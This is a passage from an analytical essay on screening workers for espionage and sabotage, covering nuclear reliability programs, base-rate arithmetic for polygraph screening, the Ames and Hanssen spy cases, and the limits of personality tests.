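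Vetting files are also a risk. In 2015 two intrusions into government computers compromised personnel records, including vetting files on over 22 million people. A completed SF-86 lists a person's debts, foreign relatives and past mistakes, which would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service choosing whom to bribe or blackmail.

### A clean record under a stolen name

An applicant can pass a background check by using someone else's identity. In May 2022 the US government warned that thousands of skilled North Korean technology workers were taking remote jobs abroad under false identities and sending most of their pay home, where it helps fund the weapons program. A worker typically applies under the name of a real American with a clean history, so the employer's checks find no problems.

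The scheme also needs accomplices in the United States. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, received company laptops at her house and kept them online, so the workers appeared to be logging in from there. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, got workers into 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. A federal judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025.

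KnowBe4, a Florida company that trains other companies' staff in security, hired one of these workers as a software engineer in 2024 after four video interviews, reference checks and a background check. The face on the calls matched the application photograph, which was a stock picture altered with AI. The new employee began loading malicious software onto the company laptop almost as soon as it arrived. When KnowBe4's security staff noticed and asked for an explanation, the employee claimed to be fixing a slow router. The staff cut the laptop off about 25 minutes after the first alert, and the company reported that it lost no data.

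Exabeam, which sells software that detects unusual behavior on company networks, had a similar experience. Its recruit got through hiring, but the company's monitoring caught them on the first day.

Both cases are encouraging, but they are a biased sample. Security companies watch new accounts more closely than most employers do, and they have a commercial reason to publicize a catch. The 309 companies in the Chapman case are probably more typical. Many of these workers also want to keep collecting wages, and a recruit who quietly does the job leaves little for monitoring to detect, so the employer may never learn that it has hired a hostile government's operator.

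The records were genuine, so a more thorough search of them would not have helped. The check also has to confirm that the records belong to the recruit. An employer can do this by meeting the recruit face to face, inspecting original documents, and handing over the laptop in person. A federal clearance investigation provides some of this protection, because an impostor would have to give fingerprints, meet an investigator, and produce neighbors and roommates who remember them under the stolen name. A foreign service could still fool the investigation, but it would need years and an agent living in the country.

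### Reliability programs for nuclear work

A security clearance rests mainly on a person's history, but people who handle nuclear weapons must also be sober, healthy and steady while on duty, and a clean record doesn't guarantee that. In 1958, Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND warned that a mentally disturbed person might set off a nuclear weapon without authority. In the early 1960s, the Defense Department set up what became the Personnel Reliability Program for everyone who handles, guards or could launch such weapons.

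A certifying official, usually the candidate's commander, reviews the security investigation, the personnel file and the medical record. The official then interviews the candidate and judges whether they are competent, dependable and willing to do the job. After certification, supervisors, doctors and colleagues must watch for and report anything that might affect the person's reliability, and the person must report it too. A divorce may call for a conversation. A course of strong painkillers may be enough for a temporary suspension, which ends when the treatment does and implies no misconduct. Lasting doubts about someone's reliability lead to decertification.

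The Department of Energy, which builds and maintains nuclear weapons, runs its own Human Reliability Program for people with unescorted access to certain nuclear materials, explosive devices, facilities and programs. In 2004 the department merged two older programs into it. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2018) revised the rules, and the eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* (2026) records further changes around the start of July 2026. Candidates still need a "Q" clearance, the department's equivalent of Top Secret, and must sign releases that give access to their records, according to the eCFR's *General requirements for HRP certification* (2026).

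Under the 2018 version, certification has four parts, and staff go through them every year:

- The supervisor reviews the person's conduct and performance at work.
- A doctor and a psychologist assess their health, with a psychological test and an interview at the start.
- A manager considers the results together with drug and alcohol tests.
- Security staff review the clearance file.

Everyone takes random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months. The alcohol limit is 0.02%, a quarter of the usual US limit for drivers. Supervisors also order tests after an incident or on reasonable suspicion. They must immediately remove from duty anyone who refuses a required post-incident test, according to the text on FindLaw.

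A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take them off the work at once, without waiting for proof, and give the reason in writing within 24 hours. In 2004 the Department of Energy described this removal as "an interim, precautionary action" and not a final finding. An older edition of the rule on Chan Robles adds that removal alone is not a reason to stop someone's pay. These provisions seem well designed, because supervisors are more likely to report a colleague if they expect the report to lead to a few weeks on other duties rather than the loss of a livelihood. People in trouble are also more likely to come forward.

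The appeal route depends on the reason for the decision. Security cases follow the procedure for contested clearances. In other cases, such as those involving health or conduct, the person can ask the local manager to reconsider or request a hearing before an independent official. The 2018 revision clarified the burden of proof at these hearings. The department's senior officials make the final decision.

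Civilian nuclear power plants follow two sets of Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, described here as they stood in 2025, when President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its regulations. The access rule, 10 CFR 73.56, covers anyone who enters a plant's protected areas without an escort, including federally licensed control room operators. The plant's owner must verify the person's identity, check employment over the past three years, obtain credit and criminal histories, ask about character and reputation, and arrange a psychological assessment. The owner must repeat the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, and every three for some of the most sensitive jobs. Workers must report their own arrests.

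The companion rule is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fitness for Duty Programs*, or Part 26. It requires drug and alcohol tests before access, at random, for cause and after certain accidents. The number of random tests each year must equal at least half the plant's workforce. A worker loses access for at least 14 days after a first positive drug test, for five years after a second, and permanently for cheating on a test. Part 26 also requires a confidential employee assistance program and a review process for workers who dispute a finding.

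Supervisors and co-workers at plants must take part in "behavioral observation", which trains them to notice and report signs of intoxication, exhaustion and odd behavior. This is arguably the most valuable part of all three programs, because someone who works with a person every day can notice changes that no database records. It works less well where crews change constantly, as when contractors arrive for a refueling shutdown, because colleagues need to know how a person usually behaves.

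Observation also fails when colleagues share the misconduct. In January 2014, Air Force investigators looking into drug possession among officers found that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been passing each other the answers to monthly proficiency exams. The inquiry implicated about 90 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews. All of them were certified under the reliability program, which required them to report one another. A Pentagon review of the nuclear forces that year criticized the program for its heavy burden of records checks and inspections.

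### What the removals count

In the mid-1970s the military program had nearly 120,000 certified people and removed about 5,000 a year, or just over 4%. By 1990 the certified force had shrunk to around 66,000, and roughly 3% lost certification that year. Power plants test workers and applicants for drugs and alcohol well over 100,000 times a year, and fewer than 1% of the tests are positive or refused.

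The recorded reasons for the 5,000 removals suggest ordinary personnel problems, rather than 5,000 averted dangers or a nuclear force full of potential saboteurs. Drug use was among the most common reasons in the 1970s, along with poor attitude, negligence, trouble with the law and psychological problems. People who smoke marijuana off duty should probably not guard warheads, but almost none of them would intend to cause a detonation.

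Nobody can check whether the people a program removed would have committed sabotage, because they lost the access they would have used. The statistics therefore don't distinguish those who would have done it from those who never would. The statistics also leave out saboteurs who kept quiet and passed every test, and people who never applied because they expected to fail. Deterring these applicants may be one of the programs' larger benefits.

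The number of removals also depends on how strictly commanders apply the rules. A commander who decertifies people for every prescription will remove far more than a tolerant commander with the same troops. Part of the decline in removals after the 1970s may reflect the military's crackdown on drugs in the early 1980s. The programs very likely reduce accidents by keeping drunk, exhausted and seriously ill people away from weapons and reactors, and this is enough to justify them. How well they prevent deliberate sabotage is much harder to judge, because sabotage has been so rare whether or not anyone was removed.

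### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering was an Air Force major with about twenty years of service, including rescue missions in Vietnam. In late 1973 he was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to join a nuclear missile launch crew. The trainees learned how to confirm that a launch order was authentic. Hering asked how he could know that the order came from a sane president.

The Air Force took Hering out of the course. It held that a launch officer did not need to know what checks existed on the president's decision. Hering answered that he did need to know, as a human being with a conscience, and that he would carry out a lawful order. In 1975 a board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. He appealed and lost, and later worked as a truck driver.

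The board cited leadership as its reason, so this was not a typical removal under the Personnel Reliability Program. But the program also requires a positive attitude towards nuclear duty, and an officer who openly asks whether an order might be mad could easily be judged to fail that requirement.

The Air Force had a serious argument. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the central problem of nuclear command "always/never," meaning that the weapons must always work when the proper authority orders it and never otherwise. Crews have minutes to act. If each officer privately assessed the president's state of mind, an enemy might doubt that a retaliatory strike would come, and the discretion that let a wise officer block an insane order would also let a deluded officer block a legitimate one. Launch officers are also badly placed to judge this, since they receive a short coded message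 underground and know almost nothing about the circumstances.

Still, Hering's question was reasonable, and the current rules do not resolve it. SEAD-4 covers people who work for the executive branch but expressly excludes the president and vice president, so the president, who can order a launch, goes through none of the vetting that a missile mechanic does. There was also reason to worry at the time. In August 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House.

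Whether Hering was a false positive depends on the program's purpose. If the program is meant only to keep weapons away from people who might use them without authority, he was about as safe as an officer can be, and removing him gained nothing. If it is also meant to guarantee that crews obey a valid order, his doubts were relevant, and the Air Force could fairly have moved him to other work, though it had much less reason to end his career.

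Conscience and unreliability both cause hesitation, so a reliability program cannot tell them apart by watching for it. How a person handles a doubt is a better guide. Hering raised his in a classroom, before he held a launch key, with people who could have answered it. An officer who had privately resolved never to launch would have had every reason to say nothing, and would probably have finished the course. Discharging Hering also showed his classmates that raising a doubt could end a career, and the program depends on people like them reporting their own doubts and each other's.

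## Why screening for rare betrayal mostly flags loyal people

Hering's case is open to argument, but a screen for spies or saboteurs mostly flags loyal people, because almost everyone is loyal. Before testing anybody, an employer can estimate how many loyal people the screen will flag.

### What a flag is worth

The estimate needs the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless people whom the screen flags. Multiplying the base rate by the sensitivity gives the dangerous people it flags, as a fraction of the whole group. Multiplying the harmless remainder by the false-positive rate gives the harmless people it flags. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really are dangerous, is the first figure divided by the sum of the two:

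positive predictive value = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. When b is tiny, 1 − b is almost 1, so the screen wrongly flags a fraction of the workforce close to f. If 1 person in 1,000 is dangerous and the screen catches 80% of them, most flags will be wrong unless the screen flags fewer than about 1 in 1,250 loyal people. No test of character or honesty comes close to that rate, and the same arithmetic applies to personality and illness tests.

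The best-known worked example concerns the polygraph, or lie detector. The machine records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions, then compares the reactions to different questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review commissioned by the US Energy Department, describes a hypothetical agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It gives the test an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is higher than its estimate for any polygraph in real screening.

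The agency can choose how strong a reaction counts as failing. If it sets the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies among its 10,000 employees, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, so a person who fails has about a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy. If it requires a much stronger reaction, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The second setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

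Passing the test also does little to lower the chance that an employee is a spy. That chance is 1 in 1,000 before the test and about 1 in 1,245 after a pass at the lenient setting. Yet the National Research Council found a widespread belief among counterintelligence officials that passing clears someone of suspicion.

The same test looks excellent in a criminal investigation. If half the suspects are guilty, then 83% of those who fail at the sensitive setting are guilty, as are 98% of those who fail at the lenient one. A detective and a security officer could therefore use the same machine equally well and disagree about whether it works.

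Nobody knows how common spies or saboteurs are, but the Council gave a rough bound. The FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Even if there had been ten, the sensitive setting would have flagged about 2,000 loyal agents for every spy it caught.

### A team of 200, and a second test

Even in a small team, where screening looks more promising, most of the people flagged are loyal. Suppose a team of 200 has one hostile member, and the employer uses the Council's sensitive setting, which flags 80% of spies and 16% of loyal people. On average, it flags 32 loyal members, and there is a 20% chance that it misses the hostile one. A flagged person has about a 1 in 41 chance of being hostile.

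That is much better than 1 in 200, but only because the example assumes that somebody on the team is hostile. At the Council's base rate of 1 in 1,000, more than four out of five teams of this size have no hostile member. The employer would still flag 32 people in each of those teams, all of them loyal, and could not tell whether its own team had a hostile member.

A second test helps, but most people flagged by both tests would still be loyal. Each independent flag multiplies the odds that a person is hostile by s ÷ f, here 0.80 ÷ 0.16, or 5. The odds for any member of the team start at 1 to 199 and rise to 5 to 199 after one flag and 25 to 199 after two.

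| Group and screen | Hostile people flagged, on average | Loyal people flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged person is hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 with 10 spies, sensitive setting | 8 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| 10,000 with 10 spies, lenient setting | 2 | 39 | 1 in 20 |
| 10,000 with 10 spies, two independent sensitive tests | 6.4 | 256 | 1 in 41 |
| 200 with 1 hostile member, sensitive setting | 0.8 | 32 | 1 in 41 |
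| 200 with 1 hostile member, lenient setting | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 in 5 |
| 200 with 1 hostile member, two independent sensitive tests | 0.64 | 5 | 1 in 9 |

The second test cuts the number of loyal people under suspicion from 32 to 5, but it raises the chance of missing the hostile member from 20% to 36%, because that person now has two opportunities to pass. A third test would raise the chance that a flagged person is hostile to nearly 40%, but the chance of missing the hostile member would be about even.

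This assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that a loyal person who fails the first is no more likely than any other loyal person to fail the second. In practice, second tests are rarely independent. Someone whose heart races under questioning on Monday will probably react the same way on Thursday, and a spy who has learned to control the reaction can do it twice. If the second test repeated the first one's mistakes, all 1,598 loyal employees would fail again and the employer would learn nothing from it.

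A second examiner doesn't solve this. The Council warned that examiners who see earlier verdicts tend to agree with them, which makes the results look more consistent but probably makes them less accurate. *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research*, a reply to researchers who defend such reviews, argues that a reviewer who disagrees with the first examiner has only added another opinion, since neither knows whether the person lied. Similarly, a background investigator who knows that someone failed a polygraph may see an ordinary debt or foreign friendship as suspicious.

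Drug testing is an example of screening with a good second test. *Policies and Toxicological Screenings for No Drug Addiction*, which covers ten years of tests on civil aviation workers, found that a more accurate laboratory method failed to confirm about 31% of the positive results from a quick first test. The laboratory method identifies the drug itself, so an antibiotic that causes a false positive on the quick test is much less likely to cause one in the laboratory. Nothing comparable can identify disloyalty, and the Council found no follow-up test more accurate than the polygraph.

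Another approach is to combine many weak signs, as automated vetting does with debts, arrests and travel. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system with 1,000 indicators that flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator. Few innocent people would match 15 by chance, but the system would still flag about 226 of them in a city of a million.

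In a workforce of 10,000, that is only about two innocent people flagged, which would be a very good result. But the calculation assumes that the indicators are independent, and a divorce can bring debts, a change of address and heavier drinking all at once. If the 1,000 indicators came in 200 groups of five that always moved together, three matching groups would be enough for a flag, and the number of innocent people flagged would rise from two to about 800. Pollanen's calculation also does not show how many real saboteurs would match 15 indicators.

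Software that looks for intruders on computer networks has the same problem. Stefan Axelsson pointed this out in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) criticizes the field for still having no clear idea of how low the false alarm rate must be.

### The evidence on polygraph screening

The Council's example overstates the polygraph's accuracy in screening. The Council drew its estimates of accuracy from 57 studies, all of which tested whether people were lying about a specific incident, usually a mock crime in a laboratory. Only four also asked the kind of general questions used in screening. The Council found one field study of real job applicants, and it was flawed.

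*The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 National Research Council report, concluded that polygraphs can detect lies about a specific incident "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection." Screening is almost certainly less accurate, because the examiner doesn't know what the person might be hiding and has to ask a broad question, such as whether they have ever given classified information to an unauthorized person. Two employees who once said slightly too much at dinner may interpret that question differently and so react differently. Testing applicants is harder still, since the examiner has to infer future spying from past behavior such as drug use.

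People can also learn to alter their breathing and other reactions, and spies have the strongest reason to learn. The Council could not establish how often this works against experienced examiners. It judged the polygraph too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. In a statement to reporters, also titled *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, the committee's chair, Stephen Fienberg (2002), said that national security was "too important to be left to such a blunt instrument." The Council advised agencies that use the polygraph anyway to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate.

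Polygraph examiners dispute this. According to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007), a report for Congress, the American Polygraph Association cites 80 research projects that put accuracy between 80% and 98%, and sees no reason why it should fall much in screening. But even a test that was right about 98% of spies and 98% of loyal people would flag about 200 loyal employees in the Council's example along with nearly all 10 spies, so about 1 flagged person in 21 would be a spy.

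*Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed the research published since the Council's report and concluded that its quality had hardly improved and that the Council's conclusions still stood. In a more recent experiment, *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection*, a polygraph correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty participants and 15 of 17 innocent ones. With that accuracy, if 1 in 1,000 people screened were a spy, about 1 in 134 of those flagged would be a spy. The test also looked for knowledge only the culprit would have, and a screener usually has no such fact to ask about.

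Automated lie detectors have done worse. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) examines iBorderCtrl, a project to detect deception among travellers. The project's system flagged about 74% of liars and 24% of truthful people. If 1 traveller in 20 lied, about 1 flag in 7 would be correct. If 1 in 1,000 lied, about 1 flag in 330 would be correct.

The Energy Department was slow to change its policy. It had begun polygraph screening in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen secrets from its nuclear weapons laboratories, and Congress later expanded the program. In April 2003 the department proposed to keep the program and received mostly critical comments, including objections from senior senators of both parties. The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) ended routine polygraph tests given without a specific cause. Cumming reports that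 the department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006–2007, instead of more than 20,000 under the earlier plan.

The Department of Energy can still require a polygraph test if an evaluation finds a possible foreign connection, if another agency demands one, or after a specific incident. It also tests some employees at random, mainly as a deterrent. The eCFR text of August 2026 keeps this structure, and the random pool includes system administrators on classified systems, who can override the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. Neither the department nor its contractors may punish anyone or recommend against their access solely because of a polygraph result, according to FindLaw's *Limits on use of polygraph examination results*. Congress put the law behind the program into a new part of the US Code in December 2025, and the version in Counsel Stack's *Department of Energy counterintelligence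 polygraph program* still refers to the Academies' review.

Polygraph screening is still common elsewhere. *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph* describes banks that test applicants and regularly retest staff in sensitive jobs.

### Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen

Aldrich Ames passed a polygraph when he joined the CIA in 1962. As far as anyone knows, that result was correct, because he began selling secrets to Moscow only in April 1985. He passed again in 1986 and 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards*. He later admitted betraying virtually all the Soviet agents he knew of who worked for the CIA and other Western services, and the CIA believed that some of them had died as a result.

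The polygraph may not have been entirely at fault when Ames passed. A Senate inquiry found that he passed despite responses that appeared deceptive, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The CIA inspector general's draft report criticized the agency for passing him when there were signs he had lied about money, according to Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames Ignored, Report Says*. Examiners who see many false alarms have good reason to dismiss a suspicious response as another one.

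His finances were better evidence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) records that he earned less than $70,000 a year and paid cash for a $540,000 house. He told colleagues that his wife's family was rich, and the CIA did not check for some time. The CIA and FBI began a joint investigation in 1991. Ames was at the top of its list of 29 employees, but investigators did not request his financial records for ten months.

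The list was valuable because it raised the base rate. If one of the 29 was a spy, each had on average a 1 in 29 chance of being the spy before any test. A failed polygraph at the Council's sensitive setting would have raised this to about 15%, which is a sound reason to examine that person's bank account. A polygraph is much more useful after investigators have narrowed the field than at the start.

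Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found in *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) that the FBI never asked him to take a polygraph or file a financial disclosure, and reinvestigated his background only once in 25 years. Moscow's services executed at least three of the sources he exposed. His colleagues saw a devout, anti-communist father of six who did not drink heavily, gamble or spend lavishly, so the usual warning signs were missing. The FBI spent years pursuing an innocent CIA employee instead.

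The Council thought that if Hanssen had taken three polygraphs during 15 years of spying, he would probably have escaped detection until he had done considerable damage, even without trying to beat the test. Based on the earlier figures, three independent tests at the lenient setting would have had about an even chance of flagging him at least once. Three tests at the sensitive setting would almost certainly have flagged him, but they would also have flagged about 41% of loyal agents.

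Hanssen ran thousands of searches on the FBI's computer system for his own name, his address and the places where he left documents for his handlers, to find out whether he was under suspicion, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The system kept a record, but the FBI reviewed such records only after an allegation. Plenty of loyal employees might look themselves up once out of curiosity, but very few would search repeatedly for the location of a Russian dead drop. If half of all spies did something like this and 1 in 1,000 loyal employees did, a flag would multiply the odds by 500 instead of 5, and about a third of the people flagged would be spies. Evidence of this kind is far more useful than a racing pulse, though these rates are guesses and the next spy may know to avoid such searches.

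### When false alarms may be worth bearing

Defenders of screening reply that nobody needs to dismiss 1,598 loyal people, since a failed test can lead to a closer look instead. This is official policy at many agencies, and it removes the worst injustice. The workload is also manageable on some assumptions. If each closer look took an investigator two weeks, investigating all 1,606 people who failed would take about 64 working years, or eight for each spy among them. Considering what Ames did, eight years of an investigator's time is not much. For the team of 200, investigating everyone who failed would take one investigator little more than a year.

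However, the follow-up investigation must be able to recognize a spy. The Council understood that at the Energy Department, investigations after a failed polygraph almost always cleared the person unless the person had confessed. If investigators clear nearly everyone who doesn't confess, they will also clear most of the eight spies who failed.

A closer look can also do harm. The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which effectively suspended the officers involved, sometimes for years. Agencies appear to avoid such backlogs by failing fewer people. The Defense Department reported significant reactions or relevant disclosures in only 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, about 3%. The Council judged that, at that rate, most serious spies would pass.

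Defenders also argue that even inaccurate polygraphs are useful because they lead some people to confess and deter others from applying. Confessions do avoid the base-rate problem, since investigators can check their details instead of relying on the charts. Cumming notes that a congressional study in 1983 found the National Security Agency's security staff more interested in what people admitted than in their test results. But the Council found no evidence that a real polygraph draws out more confessions than an inert machine that the person believes works. People also mostly confess to things less serious than espionage, and a committed spy has a strong reason not to confess at all.

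Deterrence could be worth more than detection. If the prospect of a test persuaded 5 of the 10 spies to stay away or stay honest, it would do more good than the lenient setting, which catches 2. It would also make each flag less informative, because with 5 spies left, someone who failed the sensitive test would have about a 1 in 400 chance of being a spy. Nobody knows whether deterrence works this well. The Council thought some deterrent effect was likely but was struck by how little research there was on it. Testing also drives away loyal people, and scientists at the weapons laboratories were particularly hostile to it.

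The most serious defense of such screening is that some betrayals would be terrible enough to justify almost any number of false alarms. An employer that removes everyone who fails the sensitive test loses about 200 loyal people for each spy, so the policy makes sense only if leaving a spy in place would do more than 200 times as much harm as wrongly removing a loyal employee. Compared with the lenient setting, the sensitive one removes 6 more spies and 1,559 more loyal people, or about 260 for each extra spy. The harm from a spy who could detonate a warhead may well exceed that threshold, but in most jobs it probably doesn't.

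Besides harming the loyal employees it flags, a screen that removed 16% of operators would leave a larger staffing gap than the FAA's shortage of controllers, and overworked operators cause accidents. So a strict screen makes most sense where a mistake does little harm. The Council compared a prospective baggage screener, whom an employer can replace and who can find similar work, with a nuclear physicist, for whom neither is true. Moving flagged employees temporarily to other duties on full pay, as the nuclear reliability programs do, also reduces the harm from mistakes.

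Even where the stakes justify strict screening, 2 of the 10 spies in the Council's example would pass and keep their access. An employer who fears a catastrophe therefore needs a way to stop those two from causing one, and the same safeguard would probably stop most of the other eight.

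## Whether psychological tests can predict a dangerous operator

A personality questionnaire has an apparent advantage over a polygraph in choosing operators, because it measures how someone usually thinks and behaves instead of how their body reacts during a single test. Employers use psychological tests to find traits that make a healthy person likelier to betray the job, or illnesses that could make a loyal person unsafe. Traits change slowly, so a test at hiring can measure them, but many harmless people have them. Illness can begin at any time, so even an accurate examination goes out of date.

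### Traits that go with misconduct at work

Research on personality and misconduct mostly uses two sets of traits. The Big Five, which everyone has to some degree, are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to new experience, and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and bad moods). The Dark Triad consists of narcissism (entitlement and a need for admiration), psychopathy (impulsiveness with little empathy), and Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation of other people). Researchers usually mean milder versions of the Dark Triad traits than a psychiatrist would diagnose.

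Researchers compare personality traits with "counterproductive work behavior", which ranges from skipping work and browsing the internet to theft and sabotage. *Effects of Big Five, HEXACO, and Dark Triad on Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combined 74 studies of 28,377 people. The Dark Triad had a correlation of 0.41 with misconduct, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the strongest links were with psychopathy (0.48) and Machiavellianism (0.46). The Big Five together had a correlation of only −0.18, so people with more of the desirable traits misbehaved slightly less. A larger synthesis, *Clusters of general counterproductive behavior and associated personality profiles* (2026), covers more than 850,000 people and finds that the combination of someone's Big Five traits matters more than their overall level.

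Personality is therefore clearly related to ordinary misconduct, but 0.41 is probably too high. Miao and colleagues used employees' own accounts of their misconduct even when a study also had supervisors' ratings. Someone who admits to enjoying manipulating people may be equally frank about leaving work early, while a more guarded person admits neither. The misconduct totals also combine sabotage with wasting time online, which is far more common.

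Studies closer to sabotage have a different weakness. For *Malicious insider threats in cybersecurity*, Idensohn, Flowerday and colleagues surveyed 768 US employees about Machiavellianism and insider threats. The survey measured intentions rather than actions, and most people who imagine harming an employer never do it.

*What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (Ruohonen and Saddiqa, 2024) reviewed 82 papers and found the theory weak. Many papers used the Big Five personality traits without explaining why those traits should lead to betrayal. Some inferred personality from employees' emails, and some counted depression or paranoia as personality traits. The review also notes that several of the darker traits predict good performance in cybersecurity jobs, so an employer that rejected everyone with high scores on them might lose some of its best staff.

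### Questionnaires and false answers

The best-known test is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, or MMPI. People taking its second edition, the MMPI-2, mark 567 statements true or false. The original developers chose statements that psychiatric patients answered differently from other people, even when the reason for the difference was not obvious. People taking the Personality Assessment Inventory, or PAI, rate 344 statements on a four-point scale. Both tests screen for problems such as depression, paranoia and antisocial behavior, but neither was designed to measure loyalty.

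Both also contain validity scales to detect false answers. The MMPI-2's L scale counts denials of faults that nearly everyone has. Someone who claims never to have been angry, for example, is probably not answering honestly. The K scale measures a subtler tendency to play down emotional difficulties, and the F scale counts answers that very few people give, which may be a sign of exaggeration, carelessness or real disturbance. The PAI has similar scales. A high score on L or K indicates that the applicant is presenting an unusually good picture, but not what the applicant is hiding, if anything.

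Applicants have a reason to make themselves look good. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) found that, in matched studies, the correlation between test scores and the outcomes that mattered to the employer was 0.27 when little depended on the result and 0.12 when a lot did, as in hiring. Another meta-analysis, of 80 paired samples, found a smaller drop in the correlation, of about a third.

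To see what these correlations mean for hiring, suppose that an employer rejects the tenth of applicants with the worst scores, and that scores and misconduct both follow a bell curve. At a correlation of 0.12, the figure for real applicants, the rule would catch about 17% of the people who would have become the worst 1% of employees. That is only a little better than the 10% the employer would catch by rejecting a tenth of applicants at random. At 0.27 the rule would catch about 28%, and at 0.41 about 42%, so even at the highest correlation it would miss more than half of the worst people.

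Police forces provide some of the best evidence because many test every candidate and keep records of what happens afterwards. *Identification of a Pre-Employment Psychological Evaluation Marker* (Borgogna, Aita and colleagues, 2023) compared 12,616 candidates' MMPI-2 results with later complaints. Fewer than 4% received a complaint of excessive force and 1.2% a racial complaint. The candidates most at risk of complaints had low scores on the F scale or high scores on the K scale, meaning they had presented themselves as unusually free of problems. A rule based on these scores worked on half of the sample but less well on the other half, and it flagged many officers who received no complaints.

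Borgogna and colleagues attribute those false positives to the rarity of complaints, but how rare complaints are barely affects how many good officers a rule flags. A more likely explanation is that many good candidates also try to look their best.

Other police studies are encouraging but limited. *Incremental Validity of the Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire* (2022) followed 397 officers after hiring and found that adding a test of normal personality to a shorter version of the MMPI-2 improved the prediction of 17 of 19 outcomes. *Associations Between MMPI-3 and Psychosocial History Findings Obtained in Preemployment Evaluations* (2022) examined the newest edition in police, prison, fire and dispatch candidates, but compared their scores with their past histories, not their later conduct. A background check might have found some of the same history.

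Complaints against police officers are much easier to predict than sabotage, because they are hundreds of times more common than sabotage by operators could plausibly be. Tests that predict complaints poorly are unlikely to predict sabotage any better.

US law also limits when employers can use these tests. According to *Personality Tests*, from the US Office of Personnel Management, an employer may give a test that counts as a medical examination only after offering the person a job. A federal appeals court treated the MMPI as a medical examination in 2005.

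### The critical pathway

A trait that was present for decades before a betrayal cannot explain why the betrayal happened when it did. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in the CIA's journal, Shaw and Sellers propose an explanation in four steps. A person brings a predisposition to the job, such as a personality problem, a psychiatric disorder, a history of breaking rules or risky associates. Stress from family, work or money follows. The person then behaves in ways that worry colleagues. Finally, the organization ignores the behavior or reacts so harshly that it makes things worse.

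Aaron Alexis, a Navy contractor, shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013. He had a long history of psychological problems and arrests, and he was short of money. He had told police that people were following him and sending vibrations into his body. Neither his employer nor the organization responsible for his clearance had seen the police records that documented the danger.

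Shaw and Sellers support the pathway with figures about known offenders. In a study of 24 convicted US spies, 20 had problems with alcohol. In another study, 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review or a quarrel, before they gave secrets to a foreign government.

Neither figure shows how likely an employee with these problems is to become a spy. The first gives the share of spies who had trouble with alcohol, but an employer needs the share of people with alcohol trouble who become spies. Calculating that requires a count of loyal employees with the same trouble, and the study of spies includes no loyal employees. If 1 employee in 1,000 were a spy and 1 loyal employee in 10 had trouble with alcohol, there would be about 120 loyal employees with alcohol trouble for every spy who had it. Most loyal employees have probably also had at least one bad experience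 at work over a career.

The way investigators collect these cases adds further errors. They study people who were caught, and a heavy drinker who quarrels with colleagues is probably easier to catch than a quiet, sober spy. Once they know someone is guilty, they search that person's past far more thoroughly than anyone searches an innocent colleague's, and they may interpret an ordinary divorce as a warning. In a pilot study of scores based on the pathway, known offenders averaged 52 and employees in good standing averaged 15, but the gap is partly due to the greater amount of information in offenders' files.

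Measuring how well a test predicts who will offend would require testing a large group at hiring, employing the high scorers along with everyone else, and waiting years to see who does. At 1 offender per 1,000 people, a study of 100,000 would include only about 100 offenders. No employer would give people with alarming scores control of reactors or warheads to complete the experiment.

Shaw and Sellers admit that the ability to predict who will act is "not well established", and that only a small minority of people with these predispositions ever act. But they also write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", which their evidence cannot support. Whether someone counts as well-adjusted depends partly on who is judging. Robert Hanssen's neighbors and fellow churchgoers saw an ordinary family man, while many of his FBI colleagues found him odd and aloof. If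 betrayal itself counts as proof of maladjustment, the claim is true by definition and useless for screening.

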